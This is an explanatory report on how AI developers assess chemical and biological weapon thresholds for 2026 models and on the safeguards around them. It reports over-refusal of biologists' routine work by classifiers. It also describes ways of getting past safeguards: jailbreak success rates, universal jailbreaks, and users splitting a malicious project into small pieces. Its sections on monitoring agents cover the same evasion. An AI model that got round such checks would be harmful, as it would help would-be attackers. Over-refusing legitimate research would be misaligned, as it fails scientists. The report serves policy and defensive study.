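Google's decision may be consistent with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, because its threshold depends on expected harm. But Google also cited what its model had been shown to do, while Anthropic and OpenAI cited what they could not rule out. When results are uncertain, a company that looks for evidence that a model is dangerous will tend to clear a model that would not be cleared by a company that looks for evidence that it is safe.

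### Novel weapons in early 2026

By February 2026, the harder decisions were about novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to produce these weapons, and that it could not help novices enough for them to develop any. The company called the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic rated this risk higher than the risk from known weapons, which it called "very low but not negligible", even though it was treating Opus 4.6 as over the threshold for known weapons. It had classifiers, vetting and other protections in place for known weapons, but the only measure it listed for novel ones was to keep monitoring what models could do. A model can therefore pose more risk in an area where it is below the threshold than in one where it is above it.

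The blogger thezvi agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 safeguards but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers by the time of Opus 5.

In April, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold either, although Anterola and colleagues report that the company admitted the wording literally applied to the model. The revised wording took effect on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 two days later. The company concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, its most capable model, so it did not have to decide again where the threshold lay.

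### Mythos 5 near the border

In June, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5, which was more capable than any model it had assessed before, had crossed a threshold. It also released the same underlying model generally as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. For the threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic considered what the model could do without those safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

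The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a planning exercise. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

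This suggests that Mythos 5 made up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but the exercise was small. If background made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team also had the model, so nobody can say how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. Graders only estimated the time saved, and nobody tested the plans.

Anthropic gave two other reasons to think the model might have crossed the threshold. Mythos 5 did best overall on the virus shell test and kept its performance when given potentially misleading data, which had made earlier models perform worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several red-teamers also said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

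Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to design overcomplicated solutions. It also had poor strategic judgement, and would carry out a plan even after detecting a flaw in it. The consulting firm Deloitte saw the same habit in a separate red-teaming exercise.

In a trial of attack planning, five teams developed catastrophic scenarios with help from Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one. CB-2 requires the model to replace the specialist from design through to deployment, so these gaps are also good evidence that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold.

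### Missing evidence at the upper threshold

Some of Anthropic's other reasons are less convincing. It listed its inability to test the model's biological designs in a laboratory alongside the model's weaknesses, but an untested design may work or fail. For CB-1, Anthropic treats a lack of evidence as a reason to assume the model has crossed the threshold, yet here it seems to have treated the lack of evidence, at least a little, as a reason to conclude that the model had not.

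Anthropic also pointed out that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both science and language models. This matters a great deal for a novice but less for the hypothetical team in CB-2, which has millions of dollars and could hire someone with those skills, as in effect happened in the planning exercise.

gentic.news argues that such gaps in measurement create a structural bias towards the verdict "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels so that uncertainty would favour caution. The argument fits CB-2 better than the lower thresholds, where developers have already resolved their doubts in favour of caution. Applying the same rule at the upper threshold would have a cost, though. If developers had to treat every model as over CB-2 until they proved otherwise, they might never get the proof, because the tests that could provide it would involve making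 novel weapons.

Anthropic responded to the uncertainty partly by adding restrictions on advanced biological research to Fable 5, even though it had placed the model below CB-2. It described the remaining risk as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

### Decisions that rest on an earlier model

After Mythos 5, Anthropic decided several cases mainly by comparing models. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as over CB-1 and under CB-2, and found it no more capable overall than Fable 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* attributes the model's weaker performance on the most worrying cyber and biological tasks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If so, a developer has some control over which side of a threshold a model ends up on, and some idea of the result before testing.

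Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. It was less sure how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise.

Claude Opus 5.5 became Anthropic's leading model in September 2026. Anthropic (2026) judged that it crossed the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold, and gave it the broader safeguards, which also limit some legitimate biology research. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, did not reach CB-2 either, because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It also estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities relevant to novel weapons, so it gave Sonnet 5.5 narrower safeguards.

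Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, got the least testing. Because the model was not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests and ran no trials with people. Anthropic judged that Haiku 5.5 was less capable than several models that had not crossed CB-2, so it had not crossed that threshold either.

Clearing a model by comparison with a stronger one saves a lot of work, and it is sound if the weaker model is weaker at everything the threat requires. Haiku 5.5, however, beat both Opus 5 and the much larger Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic answered that Haiku struggled to turn its predictions into new designs and to complete long, open-ended research tasks. That answer is reasonable for a small model with a clear weakness, but a mistake about Opus 5.5 would carry over to every model that Anthropic cleared by comparison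 with it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described its September 2026 decision on Astra in two slightly different ways. In its summary, it wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level for biological and chemical weapons. In its detailed account, it wrote that Astra was above the thresholds on three of four troubleshooting tests, with refusals counted as correct, and that it was therefore treating Astra as High as a precaution. It added that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change this conclusion. The detailed account is more accurate. Someone who read only the summary could think OpenAI had shown that Astra reached the High level, when it had only been unable to rule that out.

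At first, OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, but it then found evidence that the model did.

For biology, OpenAI decided that Astra was not Critical because it did not meet the threshold on any of the four design tests, including those on the human protein and the virus shell. In the third test, Astra had to predict how well the surface proteins of bat coronaviruses would let harmless test viruses enter cells. Its best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. In the fourth, it had to predict how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. Lower scores are better on that test, and Astra's best was 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40.

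OpenAI reasons that designing a new pathogen is one of several bottlenecks to reaching the Critical threshold, so a model that can't do it is below the threshold. This works for the first part of the definition, which concerns an expert developing a novel threat. But a model could also reach Critical by completing the full engineering cycle without people, and the design tests provide little evidence about that. This gap probably matters less while so much laboratory work still needs people, but it will matter more as automated laboratories improve.

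OpenAI also uses biological tests as its indicators for both biological and chemical weapons, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. But a model might be better at chemistry. Anthropic reported that red-teamers rated Mythos 5's help with chemical weapons higher than the typical rating for biological ones.

OpenAI introduced three of its four design tests with Astra and retired two older ones. The change did not affect the result, although it could look convenient. On one of the retired tests, which involved designing DNA sequences, Astra beat a freely available program 11 percent of the time, short of OpenAI's threshold of 90 percent. OpenAI says it began work on the replacements before it started testing Astra.

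The two companies interpret similar evidence very differently. Both use a virus shell test developed by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic considers a result notable if a model beats a simple use of an existing biological tool, and every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards has done so. OpenAI reports that the same tool scores 0.288 on its version of the test, but sets the threshold at 0.600. OpenAI therefore treated Astra's score of 0.528 as a reason to place it below Critical, while Anthropic treated Mythos 5's performance as one of the strongest reasons to think it might have crossed CB-2. The two versions give models different data and are scored differently, so the results can't be compared directly, but the verdict on a model clearly depends on where the company sets the threshold as well as on the model's abilities.

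### What outside evaluators confirmed

Outsiders have confirmed many of the developers' observations about what their models can do. Deloitte agreed that Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, and Dyno graded the model's RNA designs with the rubric it had used for 57 human participants.

SecureBio tested Astra before release, including a version without the usual biological refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra's scores on the Virology Capabilities Test were the highest SecureBio had seen, but that it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions requiring rare specialist knowledge. Astra improved most clearly on agentic tasks. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for Sol. It was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate plausible protein designs within the constraints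 of one of its tasks.

None of this is a second opinion on the threshold decisions. SecureBio's results, as OpenAI presents them, measure ability and don't include a judgment on whether Astra is High or Critical. METR reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 for a different threshold, which concerns automated AI research, but Anthropic reports no such agreement about CB-2.

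Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Anthropic has moved toward such audits. It says that since April 2026 its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Such a review could examine the reasoning behind a decision, which testing the model alone cannot do, but it would normally come after the model's release.

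### Whether Anthropic moved the threshold

The main argument against Anthropic is that it changed the definition of CB-2 about two weeks before it published its decision on Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as likely to speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances, which closely resembles the significant help that the February wording required.

In February, Anthropic had cleared Opus 4.6 by arguing that the model could not give such groups uplift. Anthropic could not have argued this for Mythos 5. It might still have argued that Mythos 5 fell short of the old threshold, which required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but the new wording made its conclusion much easier to defend.

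Anthropic replies that the old wording did not track the danger. A threshold that many existing models already meet can't be used to identify which new models need stronger protection, so there was good reason to change it. Anthropic had also admitted the problem before it publicly assessed Mythos 5, and it did not use the new wording to release the model without extra protection.

This is a good reason to replace the February threshold, but it doesn't show that the new one is in the right place. Suppose a model raises an expert team's chance of making a novel weapon from 2 percent to 6 percent, but the team still needs its world-leading specialist. That would triple the risk from this team without crossing CB-2. Anthropic recognised this sort of risk in Mythos 5 and acted on it, but it relied on its own judgement in that case. Its policy had no threshold between helping a team and replacing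 the specialist. The intermediate level that gentic.news proposes would add one.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also used the phrase "moving goalpost", though they were criticizing weakened promises to pause development, not CB-2. Still, a series of changes can look that way from outside even when each one is reasonable. When a company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, outsiders may not be able to tell from the resulting document whether a change was an honest correction or merely convenient for the company.

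OpenAI may soon face a similar problem. It expects to revise the preliminary thresholds on its design tests, and Astra scored not far below the 0.600 threshold on the virus shell test. If a later model scores above it, OpenAI will have to treat that as evidence that the model has reached Critical or explain why the threshold was wrong. That explanation would be easier to believe if OpenAI had changed the threshold before seeing the model's score.

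## What must follow when a threshold is crossed

A developer that treats a model as over a threshold must protect it more strongly. Anthropic described its planned protections in October 2024, seven months before it first used them. The plan had four layers: limits on who gets access, classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Separate security measures would guard the model's weights.

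Several layers of safeguards can protect a model even if none is perfect. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a request that looks harmless enough to pass one automated check may also pass another.

### What classifiers block

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training alone is too weak a safeguard for a model that has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that widely known jailbreaks could bypass the refusals of most current models. Anthropic's classifiers add a second check by blocking information that someone would need to make a chemical or biological weapon.

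*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test of an early version of Anthropic's system, using 10,000 jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4 percent of the time against a guarded one. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues reported a cheaper design that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. It evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, rather than in isolation as the earlier version did.

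A person who made 20 independent attempts, each with a 4.4 percent chance of success, would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a single answer would rarely be enough. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is a long and complicated process. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject without making the model's answers worse.

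Anthropic concedes that this assumption could be wrong, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. The classifiers should still block many such requests, but the company is less confident about how much they would reduce the risk in that case.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

The published refusal rate of 0.05 percent doesn't show how often the classifiers will interrupt a virologist's legitimate work, because it is an average across everyone who uses the model, including people who want help with a spreadsheet or a poem. That rate comes to 500 refusals in a million requests. If one request in 1,000 concerned advanced biology, and all the refusals fell on those requests, the classifiers would block half of them.

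Some evidence suggests that biologists do bear much of the burden. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates on routine tasks and attributes them partly to safeguards that respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology behind it. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals, but the complaint is plausible because vaccine researchers and would-be attackers use many of the same words.

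Anthropic lets some customers work without the classifiers, a form of trusted access. By February 2026 it had allowed up to 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company and exempted a few hundred other users. It had also made an unguarded version available to people with US security clearances on isolated government networks. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to show which of their employees need an exemption.

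Anthropic monitors exempt customers and pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys, because applicants may be dishonest and thieves may use an honest customer's account.

### Finding and fixing jailbreaks

Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they find. An average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. They try to get useful answers to eight harmful biological questions, and Anthropic uses the successful attempts to improve its classifiers. It also pays firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

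Developers need to fix jailbreaks quickly because a jailbreak helps a long weapons project only while it works. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, someone who needed the model's help on 40 separate days would have to spread the work over 200 to 400 days.

As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in at least the previous six months. Its own testing programmes had found some, however, and it had taken longer than it hoped to fix them. Its searches of private forums had found none, but it could not tell whether none existed there or the searches had missed them.

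Anthropic published these findings with some passages removed for public safety. SecureBio has since reviewed the complete chemical and biological section and describes its review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. Outsiders need this kind of access because they can't judge a safeguard from a redacted description.

### Following an agent's work

If a novice needs dozens of answers, a monitor that examines each one separately may miss the danger they pose together. Similarly, an auditor may detect a bookkeeper's theft only by comparing a year of invoices, since each one can look genuine on its own.

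An agent also does much of its work between messages, and a monitor that read only the user's instruction and the agent's final reply would miss nearly all of it. A useful monitor has to follow the sequence of tool calls, including each tool's inputs and outputs, and connect it with later sessions, such as when the user resumes the work after a week.

To monitor activity across sessions, a developer must keep records longer, which companies with confidential research may not want. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal study of how changing its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. In February, however, it had reported giving less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower, more thorough classifiers examine conversations afterwards, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

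That choice may be reasonable for a chatbot, because a real-time classifier can often recognise a dangerous answer. It is harder to defend for agents, because a single step of their work may reveal little about whether the whole task is dangerous.

*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a RAND study by Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), found that safeguards built into single biological software tools are ineffective against today's AI agents. This leaves more of the checking to the agent's developer and to the suppliers of physical materials.

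### Keeping the weights from thieves

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without any of these checks. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic intended to give staff only temporary access to the weights, and only after they had used a hardware security device, given a reason and got a colleague's approval. It also planned to leave fake weights as bait that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them, and to hire specialists to attack its systems.

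Anthropic gives this stronger protection to the weights of its models over the lower threshold. The company thinks the protection would stop most attackers, but does not claim it would stop sophisticated insiders or attackers backed by a state. Its security standard originally left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, the month the standard first applied to a model, Anthropic widened the exception to cover sophisticated insiders generally.

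The gap is tolerable for CB-1, since a novice with a science degree is unlikely to steal from a well-defended company. It matters more for CB-2, because a team with millions of dollars might be able to recruit an employee, and a state certainly could.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under METR's original design for these policies, a developer whose safeguards were not ready would stop until they were. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its earlier policies but dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

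Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In its February risk report, Anthropic also says it believes that staying among the leading companies lets it develop safety practices that others could adopt and inform the public about what AI can do. It judged the risks of its models to be low and concluded that the benefits of continuing justified them.

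But every company can reason this way. Suppose five developers have released equally dangerous models. If one withdrew its model, attackers could use the other four, so each company could truthfully say that its own release added almost no risk. Together, the five releases could still add a great deal of risk.

Anthropic partly deals with this by estimating both the risk its models add to what competitors already offer and the risk if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. In February it judged both to be very low but not negligible for known chemical and biological weapons. The second estimate is a good check on the argument about competitors, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop if that estimate is high and it has no lead over them.

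Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which the company said was already true under version 3.0. This makes pausing optional, whereas under the old promise outsiders knew what Anthropic had said it would do and could object if it didn't.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls described so far. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests, close their accounts or force them to keep a classifier switched on. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

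Open release lets researchers study models closely and lets people adapt them without depending on a few companies. But it also makes the decision before release much more important, because a later correction would reach only people who chose to install it.

Open models trail the best closed models by only six months to a year, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that Zhang cites. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology. The best models on that test, some of them open, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

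If the same delay applies to biology, the safeguards on a closed model give society several months before similar help is available without safeguards. That time is valuable if governments and suppliers use it.

Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on open release as among the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them. The evidence would have to be convincing enough to justify withholding a useful product from everyone, and current tests are poor at providing such evidence.

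### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. One way a model can contribute is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

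This is a much lower level of harm than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's framework or the comparison with COVID-19 in CB-2. It also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic and OpenAI have removed from their thresholds. Anthropic handles such differences by writing separate documents to comply with the law.

The law also has a baseline and excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

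New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, and the same wording on expert-level help with CBRN weapons.

These numbers define which risks a company has to address, not what it may release. California requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. A company would break the law if it ignored its framework or lied about it, but it might not if it openly accepted a fairly high risk and followed its published rules.

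A fixed limit would oblige a developer to keep a risky model off the market even if its own policy allowed the release. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the prohibition.

The European Union's Code of Practice goes further than a duty to publish, because signatories agree not to proceed with a model whose risk they find unacceptable. Each signatory sets its own risk tiers and limit, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The Code's description of CBRN risk covers both lower barriers for attackers and greater harm from an attack. Signing is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on the same developers.

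In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the US government should eventually be able to stop a dangerous release. The proposals would cover companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would review each company's risk report. If the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

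To prevent abuse, one version would let the agency act only on findings like these, not on its own view of the risk. The choice of evaluator would then matter a great deal, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient one. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The proposals cover biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. This makes them narrower than California's definition, and they also leave out chemical weapons, which Anthropic's own thresholds cover.

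### Checks on synthetic DNA

An attacker who got good advice from a model would still need materials. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check on these orders. The supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer seems suspicious, and decides whether to fill the order.

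Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used, if any, so it protects against misuse of open-weight models and stolen weights as well as failures of a developer's classifiers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, which may have made it easier for AI companies to support the request.

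The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* then made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

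Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these suppliers must screen orders above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse a job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

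The main advance on the 2024 framework is that NIST will test both the software and the suppliers by trying to defeat them, whereas suppliers used to declare their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

NIST also has to decide which sequences should cause concern, which is difficult because a newly designed sequence might be dangerous without closely resembling anything on a list. In early October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers would soon have to judge sequences by what they do, although the government had not issued the promised guidance. The new policy gives NIST the job of maintaining a common standard, but makes its work subject to available funding.

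*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on new US rules for synthetic DNA, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and will apply fully in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with customers both inside and outside the policy may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes one bill that would do so by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers.

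Even a complete American law would not cover every DNA supplier in the world. ChinaTalk puts China's share of suppliers at about 34 percent and argues that the American and Chinese governments should include screening in their talks, since neither has a strong reason to oppose it. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about market pressure, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell in the United States, many might adopt the same standard elsewhere. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening rules.

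### RAND's layered strategy

DNA screening is one barrier society can put in place outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes such measures as an important complement to developers' technical safeguards. In August 2026, RAND published a strategy with nine measures against a biological attack at least ten times as deadly as the COVID-19 pandemic.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) groups the measures by aim. Some would control access to dangerous information or make materials harder to obtain, while others would detect signs of misuse or deter people from trying. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told RAND (2026) that attackers could get round any one measure, so the strategy relies on obstacles along the whole path to an attack.

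Guerra proposes tiers of access to the most dangerous biological data from which AI tools learn, so that legitimate scientists could still use it while most data stayed open. Drug companies usually keep their data private, but academic researchers publish much of theirs. The proposal addresses the possibility that data, more than programming, limits what a harmful new tool could do. However, open data has helped biology advance, and scientists without a well-known institution behind them might struggle to prove that they deserve access.

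RAND also counts preparation for pandemics as a deterrent. An attacker who expects a country to detect an outbreak early and treat people quickly has less to gain from causing one. Preparation won't deter everyone, but unlike the other measures, it would help against any future pandemic, whether it began in nature or in a laboratory. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness for this reason.

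## Telling weapons work from ordinary research

Classifiers, account bans and DNA screening all depend on someone deciding which work to stop. That decision is difficult in biology because medicine and weapons development draw on much of the same knowledge. A vaccine developer has to know how a virus might change to escape the immune system, and someone who wanted a virus that vaccines could not stop would need to know the same thing. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

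Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, prefers to call such research "multi-use" because it can serve civilian science and commerce, defence, or attack (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A defensive laboratory may study the same threats as an offensive one, so its work can look alarming.

### Why people seldom state their intent

People who want a weapon have an obvious reason not to say so. In an interview with Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, contrasted the company's cases with a comic-book villain who announces a plan to kill everybody. But some people do state their aim. Wain-Hobson, who writes essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, cites a BBC article in which Google described someone asking Gemini for a complete guide to making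 weaponised biological agents. Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated, which would mean that the easiest requests to catch come mostly from the people least likely to succeed.

Researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and some learned the truth only after a promotion. If an AI company had asked these scientists what their research was for, many would have answered honestly but incorrectly.

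### What separates misuse from legitimate work

Because stated intent is unreliable, investigators have to judge by other features of the work and the person doing it. The potential scale of harm matters most for deciding how cautious to be. Anthropic's classifiers are strict about work to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous, but in two of its recent cases they largely did not impede research on toxins, which can't spread from person to person. The company says it designed them this way to keep novices from getting known catastrophic weapons.

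Specific requests are usually more worrying than general ones, but specificity separates specialists from the curious public better than it separates honest specialists from dishonest ones. For example, a question about opening a particular model of safe is more worrying than one about how locks work, but locksmiths routinely ask such specific questions.

A request is also more worrying if it concerns work close to producing or using a weapon. Many scientists study how a virus causes disease, but very few have a peaceful reason to prepare one for release. Weapons work is easier to recognise at that stage, but there is less time left to stop it.

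Koblentz told Gounder that he would check a researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of the funding, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. He doesn't consider a military connection enough to indicate weapons work, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that could threaten its troops.

Concealment is also a warning sign, but the motive can be unclear. Researchers who disguise their location to use a blocked AI model may be protecting a secret programme or, as Koblentz points out, may just want the best available tool for their careers.

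None of these features alone is enough to tell weapons work from ordinary research. A vaccine institute may send highly specific questions about a very dangerous virus, and its long public record may explain all of them. The same questions from an anonymous account would deserve a closer look.

### Steps that each look routine

The last feature is the pattern across many requests. Suppose a school lets pupils use an AI agent to study but not to write their essays. A pupil asks for five articles on the causes of the First World War, then for summaries, a list of arguments, a sample opening paragraph, and corrections to a draft. A teacher would probably allow any one of these requests, but together they could produce most of an essay.

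The pupil might also give the agent the whole task at once, and the agent would then divide it into steps itself. It would search, open articles, save notes and edit a file. Someone who saw only the instruction to save the notes could not tell whether the agent was helping a pupil to learn or to cheat.

Even the full sequence of requests can be ambiguous, because a conscientious pupil might make the same requests and then write the essay unaided. A teacher who knew the pupil's earlier work could tell the difference more easily than the company that supplied the agent. Similarly, a biologist's employer or funder may understand a project that looks suspicious in a chat record.

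In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the project into smaller pieces. For higher-risk biological work by agents, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could restrict access, require extra authorisation, keep logs and have people review the activity. A reviewer can ask why someone needs a result, which an automated check of a single step can't do.

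### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI service has 10 million users and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Malicious users | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | 99,999 |

The detector flags about 100,000 people, of whom 99, or about one in 1,000, are malicious. It is very accurate by ordinary standards, but legitimate users are so numerous that the 1 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber all the malicious users.

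The flag is still useful because a flagged user is about 100 times as likely to be malicious as a user chosen at random. It may justify withholding one answer or asking the user a question, but it would be a poor reason to close an account or call the police.

If a second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would reduce the flagged group to about 98 malicious users and 1,000 legitimate ones, so about one in 11 would be malicious.

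The scientists who use an AI model most are also the most likely to be wrongly flagged. If a detector flags only one legitimate request in 1,000, a biologist who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Real detectors are harder to judge than this invented one, because nobody knows how many users are malicious or how many the detector misses. Investigators can improve their chances by starting with a group that already raises concern. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, and even there, most of the roughly 35 separate research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

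### Five cases that stayed ambiguous

Anthropic believes that the five biological cases it disclosed in September 2026 are the first evidence of potential biological weapons misuse that any company has published from its own platform.

| Research | What raised concern | What stayed unknown | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application aimed to make the virus more harmful, with the work to take place at a military institute | Whether anyone meant to use the results in a weapon | Classifiers blocked the original requests. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and governments |
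| Bird flu | The work could have produced a virus with more pandemic potential, and the group probably had virus samples | The ultimate purpose, though the research plan was at a very early stage | Only Anthropic's weakest models helped, mostly with clerical work, planning and data analysis. Anthropic banned the user |
| The group of viruses that includes smallpox | The knowledge could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen it, and the account hid its origin | Whether anyone would use the findings for harm | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic banned the account |
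| Animal venoms | The project sought new medicines, but its methods could also produce harmful compounds, and it had state support | Whether anyone planned a harmful use | The work went largely unblocked until Anthropic banned the account |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme asked Claude to keep progress reports vague | Why the researcher wanted them vague | The work went largely unblocked until Anthropic banned the account |

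Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. Withholding these details was fair to people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the publications, funding and affiliations that Koblentz would want to see.

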